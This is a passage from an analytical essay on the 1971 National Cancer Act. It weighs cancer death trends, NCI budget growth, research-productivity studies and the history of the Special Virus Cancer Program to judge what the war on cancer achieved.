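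Another objection was that a single total for all cancers mixes the results of medical research with the results of smoking. Working backward from recent death rates with the trend data in Siegel and colleagues gives a lung cancer death rate of about 42 per 100,000 people in 1975 and about 59 in 1990. That increase of roughly 17 is as large as the whole rise in the overall cancer death rate between 1975 and its 1991 peak, so the death rate from all other cancers combined stayed about level.

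Lung cancer alone could account for the rise in total cancer mortality that Bailar and Smith reported for those years. Most lung cancer comes from smoking, so the rise was poor evidence that research had failed. But if the program had been saving large numbers of patients, deaths from other cancers should have fallen, and for about fifteen years they hardly fell. Some cancers, including cervical cancer and colorectal cancer in women, became less deadly, while others became more deadly.

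The death rate peaked in 1991, five years after the first paper, and has fallen for more than three decades. Bailar and Smith were right about the years they studied, but their trend would have been a very poor forecast. The same backward calculation suggests that a lower death rate from lung cancer accounts for about 40% of the fall, which supports Bailar's case for prevention. The other 60% came from other cancers, where screening and treatment could do more, so pessimism about everything except prevention now looks excessive.

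Treatment has improved since Bailar and Gornik called it disappointing. Drugs that block the enzyme driving chronic myeloid leukemia helped raise five-year survival from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%, and most patients can now expect to live nearly as long as other people. Melanoma, a skin cancer, is an especially clear case because the evidence comes from deaths. Its death rate had been level for two decades before new drugs for advanced disease arrived. It then fell by almost 6% a year from 2013 to 2017, even though new diagnoses were not falling.

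### How much credit belongs to prevention, screening and treatment

The most direct attempt to estimate how much each cause contributed is *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024), a modeling study led by National Institutes of Health researchers. It covered five common cancers: breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate. It used existing computer models that simulate how these cancers develop and how many people die of them.

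According to POZ, a health magazine, the researchers compared four scenarios: no advances after 1975, only the advances in prevention and screening, only those in treatment, and all of them. The difference in deaths between the first and last scenarios, about 5.9 million, is the number of deaths the advances averted. Prevention and screening accounted for 4.75 million of these, or 80%.

| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Where the credit went |
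|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% to less smoking |
| Breast | 1.03 million | About three-quarters to treatment, the rest to screening |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% to screening, including the removal of growths before they became cancer; the rest to treatment |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% to screening, the rest to treatment |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | All to screening, including the removal of abnormal tissue before it became cancer |

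Excluding lung cancer leaves about 2.5 million averted deaths and lowers the share due to prevention and screening from 80% to about 55%. Treatment accounts for the other 45% or so. The 80% figure, which some people quote to show that treatment research achieved little, mostly reflects the decline of smoking.

The choice of cancers also favors prevention and screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Impact of Prevention and Screening on Mortality From Five Common Cancers*, the researchers picked common cancers for which methods of prevention, early detection or treatment exist. These five account for nearly half of cancer diagnoses and deaths. The study leaves out leukemia, lymphoma, myeloma and melanoma, which have no national screening programs and have seen some of the largest gains from treatment. It also ends in 2020, so it covers only a few years of the newest lung cancer drugs. Goddard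 and colleagues note that before 2014, lung cancer treatment mostly eased symptoms.

There is also no perfectly fair way to split the credit between screening and treatment. Suppose 100 women would die of breast cancer without screening or treatment. Screening alone cuts this to 95, treatment alone to 75, and the two together to 60. Separately they save 5 and 25 women, or 30 in all, but together they save 40. The extra 10 women needed both an early diagnosis and a treatment that worked, so crediting them to one or the other is a convention.

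Siegel and colleagues used a simpler method. They estimated how many people would have died if cancer death rates had stayed at their peaks, reached in 1990 for men and 1991 for women, and subtracted the number who did die. This gives 4.8 million deaths averted through 2023 for all cancers. The figure from Goddard and colleagues is larger even though it covers only five cancers, partly because they started in 1975 and partly because lung cancer deaths could have kept rising well past 1991 if people had kept smoking as before. Both totals depend on a guess about how many people would otherwise have died, and neither is a direct count of lives saved by research.

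Differences between states are independent evidence that smoking is important. In Utah, where 6% of adults smoke, cancer kills about 122 people per 100,000 each year. In Kentucky, where about 18% smoke, it kills 180. Lung cancer alone accounts for nearly 60% of the gap. The states also differ in other ways, including income and access to care, but the same drugs are available in both.

Treatment has become more important in recent years, even for lung cancer. Attobrah reports that between the early 2000s and the early 2020s, men's lung cancer diagnoses fell by 38% and their deaths by 52%. Deaths fell further than diagnoses because the number of deaths per diagnosis dropped by almost a quarter. Among women, diagnoses fell by only 15% and deaths by 37%, so fewer deaths per diagnosis explain more of the decline in deaths than fewer diagnoses do. Earlier detection also helped, as the share of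 women's lung cancers found before they had spread rose from 19% to 33%. Only about 18% of people who should have regular lung scans were up to date with them in 2024, which limits how much of the change organized screening can explain.

For cancer as a whole, Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival among patients at the same stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019. Comparing patients at the same stage removes some, but not all, of the distortion from early diagnosis. A more sensitive scan can move a patient with a tiny distant tumor from the "regional" group to the "distant" one. Average survival then improves in both groups, because that patient was among the sickest in the first and is among the healthiest in the second.

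Lara and Hershman (2026), in an editorial also titled *Cancer statistics, 2026*, cite the best evidence that federally funded treatment research lengthened patients' lives. The study they cite estimated that treatment trials in the NCI's national network had added 14.2 million years to patients' lives since 1980. The estimate is based on treatments that were compared in trials, so it is less prone to lead-time bias than national survival figures. It still depends on assumptions about how many patients outside the trials received the better treatment and how long they benefited.

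None of these studies separates the effect of the 1971 Act from what would have happened without it. The campaign against smoking was already under way. The Surgeon General had warned in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and Congress had voted in 1970 to ban cigarette advertisements from radio and television. Adult smoking fell from 42% in 1964 to around 10% today, mostly through warnings, taxes, restrictions and changing habits. This decline was the biggest single reason for the fall in cancer deaths, and it owed the least to the laboratory discoveries that advocates had hoped the money would produce. The NCI did pay for some of the research on smoking and screening, so it deserves part of the credit for prevention.

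### Results in 1976, 2000 and 2026

In 1976, the year by which Lasker's allies had hoped to conquer cancer, the death rate was no lower than when they began. About half of patients survived five years. Doctors could already cure many cases of testicular cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, for which five-year survival was 83% and 72%, respectively. Half of children with leukemia survived five years. But there was still no general cure, and five-year survival was only 12% for lung cancer and 3% for pancreatic cancer.

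By 2000 the cancer death rate had fallen for nine years and was back to about its 1971 level. Five-year survival had risen above 60%, partly through earlier diagnosis. Testicular cancer had become curable in nearly all patients, and deaths from breast, prostate and colorectal cancer were all falling. But lung cancer survival had improved by only about three percentage points since the mid-1970s, and women's death rate from the disease was still rising.

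In 2026 the country has made much progress but is still far from the original goal. Seven in ten patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, but not all of them are cured. Some cancers return later, and many people with chronic myeloid leukemia stay well only because they keep taking their drugs. Siegel and colleagues expect about 2.1 million new diagnoses and 626,000 cancer deaths this year. Smoking will cause roughly 183,000 of those deaths, more than half a century after the Surgeon General warned about it.

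## How much did research effort grow, and what did it buy?

The NCI's budget grew by a factor of 3.5 between fiscal 1971 and fiscal 1977, or about 2.3 after inflation. Its cumulative funding grew by a much smaller factor, because it had been paying for research since the late 1930s. Survival improved as research expanded, but from the mid-1980s each new study seems to have improved it less. The evidence on how much of the gain depended on the budget surge is indirect.

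### The surge, year by year

Rettig lists what Congress authorized and appropriated for the NCI. The last column converts the appropriations to 2024 dollars with the consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Change from previous year | Appropriated, in 2024 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 233 | +29% | 1.8 |
| 1972 | 420 | 379 | +62% | 2.8 |
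| 1973 | 530 | 492 | +30% | 3.5 |
| 1974 | 640 | 527 | +7% | 3.4 |
| 1975 | 804 | 692 | +31% | 4.0 |
| 1976 | 899 | 762 | +10% | 4.2 |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 815 | +7% | 4.2 |

Consumer prices rose by half over these six years, which offset much of the increase. Nearly all the real growth came in 1972, 1973 and 1975. Some of the growth was also not due to the Act. Federal fiscal years then began in July, so the 29% rise in fiscal 1971 came before the law, and fiscal 1972 was almost half over when Nixon signed it.

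Some of the new money did not go to research. The NCI's cancer control program, which promoted the use of existing knowledge, grew from $5 million in fiscal 1973 to $34 million in fiscal 1974. This growth accounted for $29 million of the institute's $35 million increase that year, so the research budget hardly grew before inflation and shrank after it. The institute was also moving money from contracts, which its own officials directed, to grants for projects that scientists proposed. Contracts and grants had equal shares in 1972, and by 1974 grants had 55%.

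### Half a century of appropriations

The National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations* continues the record to the present. These figures are for selected years and are adjusted for inflation in the same way.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ billion) | In 2024 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
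| 1977 | 0.82 | 4.2 |
| 1983 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| 1992 | 1.99 | 4.4 |
| 1998 | 2.55 | 4.9 |
| 2004 | 4.77 | 7.9 |
| 2014 | 4.92 | 6.5 |
| 2020 | 6.44 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 7.35 | about 7 |

A long slump followed the crash program. By 1983 the budget, adjusted for inflation, was about a quarter below its 1977 level, and it did not pass that level until 1992. A second surge began in the late 1990s and ended around 2004, when the budget reached its highest real value so far. The real budget grew by a factor of 2.3 during the six-year surge of the 1970s, but by a factor of only about 1.7 over the next 49 years. Scientists' pay and laboratory costs have tended to rise faster than consumer prices, so the amount of research probably grew somewhat less than the real budget.

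The size of the budget is still disputed politically. For fiscal 2026, the NCI's director asked for $11.5 billion, the president proposed $4.5 billion, and Congress settled on $7.35 billion.

### Why the published totals disagree

Sources give conflicting figures for these budgets, but most of the differences are easy to explain. For 1976, the National Cancer Institute now gives $915 million, while Rettig gives $762 million. The higher figure includes an extra three months, which had their own budget because the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October that year. Treating it as a twelve-month figure makes it look as if Congress cut the budget by $100 million in 1977, when Congress raised it.

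For 1974, Rettig gives $527 million, while the National Cancer Institute's *Historical Budget Information* lists $551 million. The difference is under 5% and doesn't change any of the conclusions here. The law authorized $400 million for the main program in its first year, and Rettig's figure of $420 million also includes the separate sum for cancer control.

The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971* puts the increased funding at nearly $700 million over the first seven years. That is roughly how much the annual budget rose, from $233 million in 1971 to $937 million in 1979. The total extra funding was far larger, because from 1972 to 1978 the NCI received about $3 billion more than it would have if its budget had stayed at $233 million a year.

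At the other extreme, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) puts its total appropriations from 1938 to 2025 at $181.6 billion. This sum isn't adjusted for inflation, so recent years dominate it. In unadjusted dollars, the NCI received more in 2025 than in its first forty years combined.

These totals leave out cancer research funded by charities, drug companies, other federal agencies and foreign governments. The NCI's plan for fiscal 1978 proposed $852 million for the institute, out of a national cancer effort of more than $1.2 billion. That would make the NCI about 70% of the American total, so its budget is a fair guide to the surge.

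### A big rise in annual spending, a smaller rise in the total

Research builds on earlier research, so the total amount done to date may matter more than the amount done in any one year. The surge was much smaller when measured by that total.

Subtracting the later years from the NCI's running totals leaves about $2.1 billion for 1938 to 1970. If most of that was spent in the 1960s, it was worth perhaps $2.6 billion in 1971 dollars. Suppose Congress had then held the budget at its 1971 level, adjusted only for inflation.

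| In 1971 dollars | Spending in fiscal 1977 | All spending, 1938–1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget held at its 1971 level | $233 million | $4.3 billion |
| Actual budget | $545 million | $5.8 billion |
| Increase due to the surge | 134% | 35% |

The surge more than doubled annual spending but raised total spending by only about a third. The extra $1.5 billion paid for about six and a half more years of work at the 1971 pace. That is a substantial amount of research, but much less than people may imagine when they hear that the budget more than tripled.

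### What research productivity means

Research productivity is the amount of progress that one unit of research effort produces. The best-known attempt to measure it is by four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who began with a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

If research productivity stays constant, twice as many researchers will make progress twice as fast. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" shows that productivity mostly fell in the cases it covers. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in that field had fallen by a factor of more than 18.

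"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Spending on individual diseases is hard to separate out, so for cancer it counts scientific papers instead.

### The cancer case, step by step

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting publications indexed under "neoplasms", the technical word for tumors, in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They also made a narrower count of the papers that reported clinical trials.

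They measured progress by years of life saved, which they estimated by multiplying three numbers: the share of all deaths that cancer causes, the average number of years a person loses by dying of cancer, and the percentage fall in cancer mortality. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, people who die of it lose an average of 16 years, and cancer mortality falls by 2%, the gain is 0.25 × 16 × 0.02 = 0.08 years per person, or 80 years per 1,000 people.

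Research productivity is measured here as years of life saved per publication. From 1975 to 2006, the number of cancer publications rose 3.5-fold, and productivity fell by a factor of 1.2. The number of clinical-trial publications rose 14.1-fold, and years of life saved per clinical-trial publication fell by a factor of 4.8.

The same figures imply that progress sped up, though by less than the growth in papers. If the number of papers rose 3.5-fold and progress per paper fell by a factor of 1.2, then research was saving about 2.9 times as many years of life in 2006 as in 1975. The clinical-trial figures give the same result because both calculations use the same measure of progress.

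Research productivity fell less for cancer as a whole than for breast cancer or heart disease. For breast cancer, it fell by a factor of 8.2 counting all publications and 22.6 counting clinical trials. For heart disease, from 1968 to 2011, the factors were 5.3 and 25.3.

Research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, so the decline from 1985 to 2006 was steeper than the decline over the whole period. Each clinical-trial publication was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 in 2006. The number of years saved peaked around 1990, at more than 100 per 1,000 people, and dropped to about 60 in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later.

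If that is right, returns rose from 1975 to 1985 and then collapsed. Someone judging the war on cancer in 1985 might therefore reasonably have asked for more money. Because the record from 1975 on contains both trends, it doesn't support a single rule about how fast returns diminish.

### How much the answer depends on the measure of effort

The number of papers imperfectly measures the amount of research. Scientists may publish more papers about the same amount of work, and indexers may label clinical trials more thoroughly over time. Either change would exaggerate the growth in effort and the fall in productivity. PubMed also covers journals from around the world, but the years of life saved are counted only for Americans, so the calculation leaves out the benefits to patients elsewhere.

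By contrast, the NCI's real budget rose only 1.9-fold from 1975 to 2006, according to its appropriations and the consumer price index. Dividing the same 2.9-fold rise in progress by the rise in each measure of effort gives these results.

| Measure of effort, 1975–2006 | Growth in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| NCI appropriation, after inflation | 1.9-fold | Rose by a factor of about 1.5 |
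| All cancer publications | 3.5-fold | Fell by a factor of 1.2 |
| Clinical-trial publications | 14.1-fold | Fell by a factor of 4.8 |

The first row overstates productivity, because it credits the NCI with progress that drug companies and foreign laboratories also paid for. The last row probably understates it, since clinical trials are only one part of cancer research. But anyone estimating how much progress a given amount of effort produces has to choose a row, and that choice determines whether productivity rose or fell.

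### The weakness in the measure of progress

The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) explains that, to measure progress, Bloom and colleagues calculated cancer mortality from five-year survival among people aged 50 and over. In their formula, a rise in survival from 50% to 60% counts as a 26% fall in mortality, even if survival rose only because doctors found tumors earlier.

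Early detection could have produced part of the rise and fall in the number of years saved. The PSA test for prostate cancer came into wide use just as that number peaked. A test like this raises the survival rate as its use spreads, but adds little once most men have had it. The calculation would therefore show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown even if treatment had improved at a steady pace.

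Survival figures also leave out prevention. Bloom and colleagues used the death rate for heart disease because much of the progress came from people never getting the disease. Much of the progress against lung cancer also came from prevention, but their cancer figures don't count the benefit of research that persuaded people to stop smoking.

The age-adjusted death rate, which rose until 1991 and then fell increasingly fast, would have shown almost the opposite pattern. By that measure, cancer research had a negative effect in the 1970s and 1980s and its largest benefit after 2000. This measure is misleading too, because smoking drove much of the change. Still, the result reverses when the measure changes, so it is weak evidence that cancer research ran into sharply diminishing returns after 1985.

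### The dispute over what counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticized the study on more basic grounds in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). They were responding to the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, in which the medical results range, as in the working paper, from a 1.2-fold to a 25.3-fold fall in productivity.

They argued that the answer depends on how much progress one "idea" is assumed to produce. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, which gives the 18-fold fall in productivity. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show productivity rising about 64,000-fold. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues assumed that each idea adds a fixed number of years of life, because life expectancy has historically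 risen in a straight line.

Guzey and colleagues objected to the switch and proposed another definition. The risk of dying rises steeply with age, so each extra year of life should be harder to gain than the last. They suggested treating life expectancy as the natural logarithm of the number of ideas, so that adding a year requires multiplying the total number of ideas by about 2.7. By their calculation, research productivity under this definition rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

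They also complained that the method is circular. If economists define an idea so that the historical trend always counts as a steady flow of ideas, productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They said they focused on steady percentage growth because that is what raises living standards. They argued that if even straight-line progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be harder still. They also asked whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally good researchers were advancing computer chips in 1975 and 2005.

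The reply works well for economists who want to know whether a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing, but it doesn't settle whether medical ideas have become rarer. The charge of circularity is weaker for cancer than for life expectancy in general, though, because the years saved from cancer did not follow a steady trend. They roughly tripled, with a large rise and fall along the way. If the method simply turned growth in effort into a fall in productivity, measured productivity for all publications would have dropped by a factor of 3.5 instead of 1.2.

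The logarithmic measure is also partly arbitrary. Nothing known about cancer implies that the next year of life takes 2.7 times as many ideas, and measuring life in months or decades would change the formula's result. For judging the war on cancer, it is safer to estimate how many years of life the research saved than to count ideas. The definition of an idea then matters only for explaining why the return changed, since scientists may have found fewer ideas or each idea may have helped patients less.

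### Did cancers with more new ideas see better results?

Comparing types of cancer avoids some of these problems, because changes that affect all cancers alike don't affect the comparison. *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality* (2019), by the Columbia University economist Lichtenberg, describes two such studies.

The first study measured how new the ideas were in research on each type of cancer. The National Library of Medicine labels medical articles with standard subject terms and adds terms as new concepts appear. The list grew from 15,800 terms in 1955 to 27,800 in 2015. For each cancer, Lichtenberg calculated the share of subject terms on its articles that were recent, such as those created after 1975. A high share suggests that new concepts had reached research on that cancer.

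Lichtenberg then tested whether the cancers with the largest rise in new ideas also had the largest gains for patients. Suppose the share of recent terms rises by 20 percentage points for one cancer and 10 for another, and survival improves by 8 points for the first and 5 for the second. The first cancer's extra 10-point rise in recent terms would then go with an extra 3-point gain in survival. He made this comparison across most types of cancer and adjusted for the number of patients and their average age at diagnosis.

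Five-year survival was strongly related to the novelty of articles published 12 to 24 years earlier, but unrelated to the novelty of articles from the previous nine years. Survival for all cancers combined rose from 52.1% to 61.2% between 1994 and 2008, and Lichtenberg estimated that new ideas from 12 to 24 years before may account for about 70% of the rise. The number of deaths and the years of life lost before age 80 showed the same delay, which is reassuring because earlier diagnosis alone can raise five-year survival without preventing deaths.

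If the delay is typical, research from the surge years of 1972 to 1977 would have reached patients between about 1984 and 2001. Bailar and Smith's figures end before 1984. The delay also changes how to read the productivity figures, which compare each year's papers with that same year's progress. The peak in years saved around 1990 would correspond to research published between 1966 and 1978, which includes the whole surge. This fits the view that the extra money helped, though the PSA test could also explain the timing.

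Lichtenberg's estimates imply that new ideas cut the rate of premature cancer death by 38%, which is hard to take at face value because the rate actually fell by 8%. Lichtenberg suggests that part of the gap arose because fewer people were dying of heart disease, which left more to die of cancer. Another possible reason is that a comparison between cancers shows only which ones did better than others. Turning it into a national total requires assuming that nothing would have improved without the new ideas, or that other forces were making things much worse.

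A cancer that is starting to respond to treatment may also attract scientists with new ideas, so the progress may partly explain the novelty. Progress seems to attract money too. In *Incidence, Mortality, and Federal Research Funding by Cancer Type in the US*, Mohindroo and Thomas (2026) report that federal funding in fiscal 2025 was $1.58 billion for breast cancer, $440 million for pancreatic cancer and $289 million for lung cancer, which kills the most people. They attribute these differences partly to earlier breakthroughs, existing research centers and successful advocacy. Breast cancer's high funding and its patients' good outcomes may therefore have each helped to cause the other.

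Lichtenberg's study also measures new ideas rather than spending. It supports the claim that research helps patients after a long delay, but it can't show how many of the ideas would have appeared on a smaller budget.

### Why comparing countries settles little

We could test what the money bought by comparing cancer death rates in the United States with those in countries that never declared a war on cancer. If American rates fell no faster, the money might seem wasted.

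Comparing cancer deaths between countries misses the benefits of research spending to the extent that doctors share discoveries across borders. Suppose American research produces a drug that cuts deaths from some cancer by 20%, and hospitals in the United States and Canada adopt it in the same year. Deaths fall by 20% in both countries, so the comparison shows no benefit from American spending, even though that spending produced all of it.

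Lichtenberg's second study avoids part of this problem by using differences in which drugs were on sale for 19 types of cancer in 36 countries. Japan and Portugal, for example, launched almost the same average number of drugs per cancer from 2006 to 2015, but Japan launched four more than Portugal for leukemia and four fewer for ovarian cancer. If new drugs help, Japan should do relatively well against leukemia and relatively badly against ovarian cancer.

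The study measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to early death along with years of poor health. Each drug launched between 2006 and 2010 reduced the harm from its type of cancer in 2015 by an estimated 5.8%, and each one launched between 1982 and 2005 reduced it by about 2.6%. Together, the drugs launched from 1982 to 2010 cut the harm by about 23%. Drugs launched in the four years before 2015 made no visible difference.

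These results are good evidence that new drugs helped once doctors could prescribe them, but they don't show who paid for the discoveries. Portugal could benefit from a drug that began in an American laboratory, and the United States could just as well benefit from one that began in Portugal.

### What would have happened without the surge?

Without the campaign of 1970 and 1971, cancer research would have continued on a smaller budget. The NCI already had $233 million a year, and other countries and private companies had their own programs. The added money might have gone to neighboring fields, where NIH officials had wanted to put most of Nixon's extra $100 million. If Marston was right that cancer research most lacked basic knowledge of living cells, some of the research in those fields might eventually have helped cancer patients.

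By 1977, the surge had paid for about six and a half extra years of work at the 1971 pace. A program with a flat budget would have needed until about 1984 to do the same amount, so six and a half years is a rough ceiling on the time the surge could have saved by then. It would have saved that much only if every extra dollar had been as useful as the earlier ones, all the additional work could have gone on at once, and no one else would have done it. Each condition is doubtful, so the real saving was probably smaller. Spending also stayed above its 1971 level after 1977, which would have widened the lead later, though Congress might well have raised the budget eventually without a war on cancer.

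Even a small saving of time could have prevented many deaths. Goddard and colleagues estimate that screening and treatment averted about 2.5 million deaths from five common cancers. If the number of deaths averted each year rose steadily from zero in 1975 to a peak in 2020, a one-year delay in this progress would have led to about 110,000 more deaths from those cancers by 2020. A three-year delay would have led to about 320,000 more.

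A saving of that size would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. The cancer death rate has lately fallen by about 1.5% a year, so a program that ran one year ahead would lower the rate at any given date by about 1.5%. Changes in smoking alone have had a far larger effect.

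## Was the science of 1971 too immature for a crash program?

The science was too immature for the goal advocates had named. In 1971 nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one, so nobody could plan a general cure the way engineers had planned the moon landing. This largely explains why the program missed its target date. It is a weaker argument against the spending, because much of the new money funded research into the missing biology.

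### What the explanation claims

Arthur Upton, who directed the NCI from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the war on cancer was moving more slowly than the Manhattan Project or Apollo had. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of anniversary statements by people who had run or created the program, he recalled that he usually answered that those were engineering projects, while cancer research needed new science. Nixon had made the same distinction in February 1971. Upton said nobody could schedule the work on cancer, or even predict what research it would need, until scientists understood the biology better.

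This explanation claims both that a cure depended on knowledge nobody had in 1971 and that extra money could not have produced that knowledge by 1976. People usually argue for the first claim at length and assume the second. But a crash program can fund basic research as well as engineering, and more money should speed up that research unless most of its steps have to be done one after another.

### What scientists knew in 1971

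Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971), published a month after Nixon's State of the Union address, describes the field well. Biologists knew the structure of DNA and how cells use it to make proteins. They knew that radiation and some chemicals cause cancer, presumably by damaging DNA, and that viruses cause it in animals. Doctors had about 30 drugs that could shrink tumors. Most of these interfered with the copying of DNA, so they worked best against cancers in which many cells were dividing at once, such as acute leukemia. No drug worked as well against solid tumors, and researchers were testing some 15,000 compounds a year in search of better ones.

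In 1971, nobody knew which genes were involved in human cancer. Researchers could purify a virus and study its few genes, but they had no comparable way to analyze the genes of a cell (Fan, 2011, *Cell Transformation by RNA Viruses*). They also did not know why the immune system tolerates tumors, or whether viruses caused any of the common human cancers.

The most exciting recent discovery was reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that Howard Temin and David Baltimore found independently in 1970. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. Some viruses carry their genes as RNA, and this enzyme copies them into DNA, which explained how such a virus could change a cell permanently. Other scientists soon detected similar activity in cells from leukemia patients and hoped to treat cancer by blocking it. Temin told Newsweek that "it would require fantastic luck for a useful therapy to come immediately." One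 virologist recalls in *Sixty Years at the Rega Institute* that he gave mice with leukemia a drug that strongly blocked the enzyme, with no benefit.

Newsweek reported that no cure was in sight. Yet Frank Rauscher, then a senior virologist at the NCI, considered it realistic to cut cancer deaths by a third by 1980 and by two-thirds by 2000. The cancer death rate was slightly higher in 1980 than in 1971.

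The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who supported the Act, judged the situation better. He wrote in 1971 that recent advances had produced "only a few answers centrally connected with human cancer", though scientists could at last ask sensible questions about the cancer cell, and he warned that they did not know enough for a direct attack. His warning is important because he gave it before the money was spent, as did Nixon's science adviser and the head of the NIH, whereas it is easy to say that the science wasn't ready once a project has failed.

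### What the bomb and the moon landing started with

*Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) argues that large research projects succeed when scientists already understand the basic science behind the goal. The table extends the paper's comparison.

| Project | Known before the large spending | Left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | Uranium atoms can split (1938–39) and release neutrons that can split others (1939); plutonium splits too (1941) | Produce enough uranium-235 and plutonium; design a weapon |
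| Apollo moon landing, from 1961 | Newton's laws of motion and gravity (1687); large liquid-fuel rockets (1940s); a human in orbit (April 1961) | Build a much bigger rocket, a lander, and systems for guidance, docking and life support |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | The structure of DNA (1953); several causes of cancer; drugs that work against a few cancers | Find out what makes a human cell cancerous, then develop and test treatments based on it |

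Physicists on the Manhattan Project also had to learn new science along the way. The project was already under way when they achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in December 1942. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from their reactors would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned, and they had to develop a different design in about a year. But they knew what they were trying to make happen and could calculate roughly how much material it would take, while cancer researchers had no equivalent calculation.

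Later writers credit the best-known version of this argument to Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, who supposedly compared an all-out effort against cancer to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The attribution is doubtful because the remark is hard to trace to anything he published or to a dated interview. It also doesn't fit well with his work at the time. He was studying reverse transcriptase in leukemia patients, and he told Newsweek he believed the work was revealing "central information about the nature of the cancer cell". He also held an $800,000 contract from an NCI program that planned its research like a moonshot. He might still have thought a crash program premature, but Lederberg is a much more reliable source for that view.

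Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible* quotes Benno Schmidt, who chaired the Senate's panel, recalling in 1995 how depressing it was that nobody knew what cancer was. Schmidt said the panel had always understood the need for basic research. That may be true, but the panel's 1970 report, which asked for money, was much more hopeful than his later account.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

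The NCI had already been running a crash program for seven years when Nixon signed the Act. In 1964 it launched what became the Special Virus Cancer Program, which aimed to find viruses that cause human cancer and develop vaccines against them. The idea was sensible. In 1910 Peyton Rous had discovered a virus that causes tumors in chickens, and in the 1950s researchers found several that cause leukemia in mice. Carl Baker, the NCI's director when the Act passed, describes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* how the mouse results made a neglected subject exciting.

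The virus theory also offered a way around the missing knowledge. If viruses caused most human cancer, a vaccine might prevent it before anyone had worked out what goes wrong inside the cell. Vaccines had recently brought polio under control, although nobody understood in detail how the virus damages nerve cells.

The fullest account of the program from the time is *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade, 1971), published in *Science* the day after Nixon signed the Act. The program's annual budget had grown from $10 million to $36 million, about 15% of the NCI's total, and was due to reach $49 million the next year. Its managers used planning methods from the space and military programs. Their charts linked boxes labeled with terms such as "decision point" and divided the development of a vaccine into five phases and three subphases. Working scientists in the program considered the charts absurd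 but harmless.

The NIH normally supported research through grants, which other scientists reviewed, but the virus program gave out all its money in contracts. Three branch chiefs controlled between $6 million and $9 million each. The NIH panel that reviewed virology grants for the whole country had about $6 million to distribute.

Committees that included outside scientists were supposed to check the contracts. But Wade found that six of the nine members of one committee held contracts from the program and two more worked for the NCI. Members who voted against a contract had to justify it in writing, while an abstention counted with the majority. Most of the critics Wade cited would not give their names because they feared losing their funding. Many worked at universities, which generally preferred grants to contracts, so they were not neutral.

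In 1971 three teams funded by the program each announced a probable human cancer virus. Rivals within the program concluded that one was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, though later tests made this less certain. They dismissed another, from human tumor cells grown in cats, as a cat virus. The third team announced its virus in direct response to the second team's announcement. None of the three proved to be a cause of human cancer.

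Robert Huebner, the most influential of the branch chiefs, told Wade that discoveries were coming "10 to 20 times faster" than they would have without the program. He and other officials gave reverse transcriptase as an example, saying that learning as much about it through ordinary grants would have taken ten years. The program had supplied researchers with $4.5 million worth of virus for these studies. A scientist prominent in the field blamed this supply for "all this terrible work", and several virologists thought work funded by grants would have been slower but sounder. Temin and Baltimore had discovered the enzyme without the program's money, although the program did supply Baltimore with virus. Huebner may have been right that many laboratories working together could follow up a discovery quickly, but his example doesn't show that they could make one.

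### The Zinder report

Complaints about the program grew until the NCI's advisory board asked a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review it. The committee found that the program was "full of conflicts of interest", according to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974). Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. As the targets of 1964 became less clear and the money kept growing, the program seemed to have become "an end in itself".

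The money also went to relatively few people. In fiscal 1972 the virus program spent $42 million on 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each. The NIH spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, or about $60,000 each. Zinder's committee wanted the NCI to end every existing contract over three years and open the program to competition, with outside scientists in the majority on the review groups. According to the Cancer History Project, the advisory board adopted the recommendations as its policy.

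But Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the NCI was spending about the right amount on studying them. Even the program's harshest official critics did not see that most cancers have other causes.

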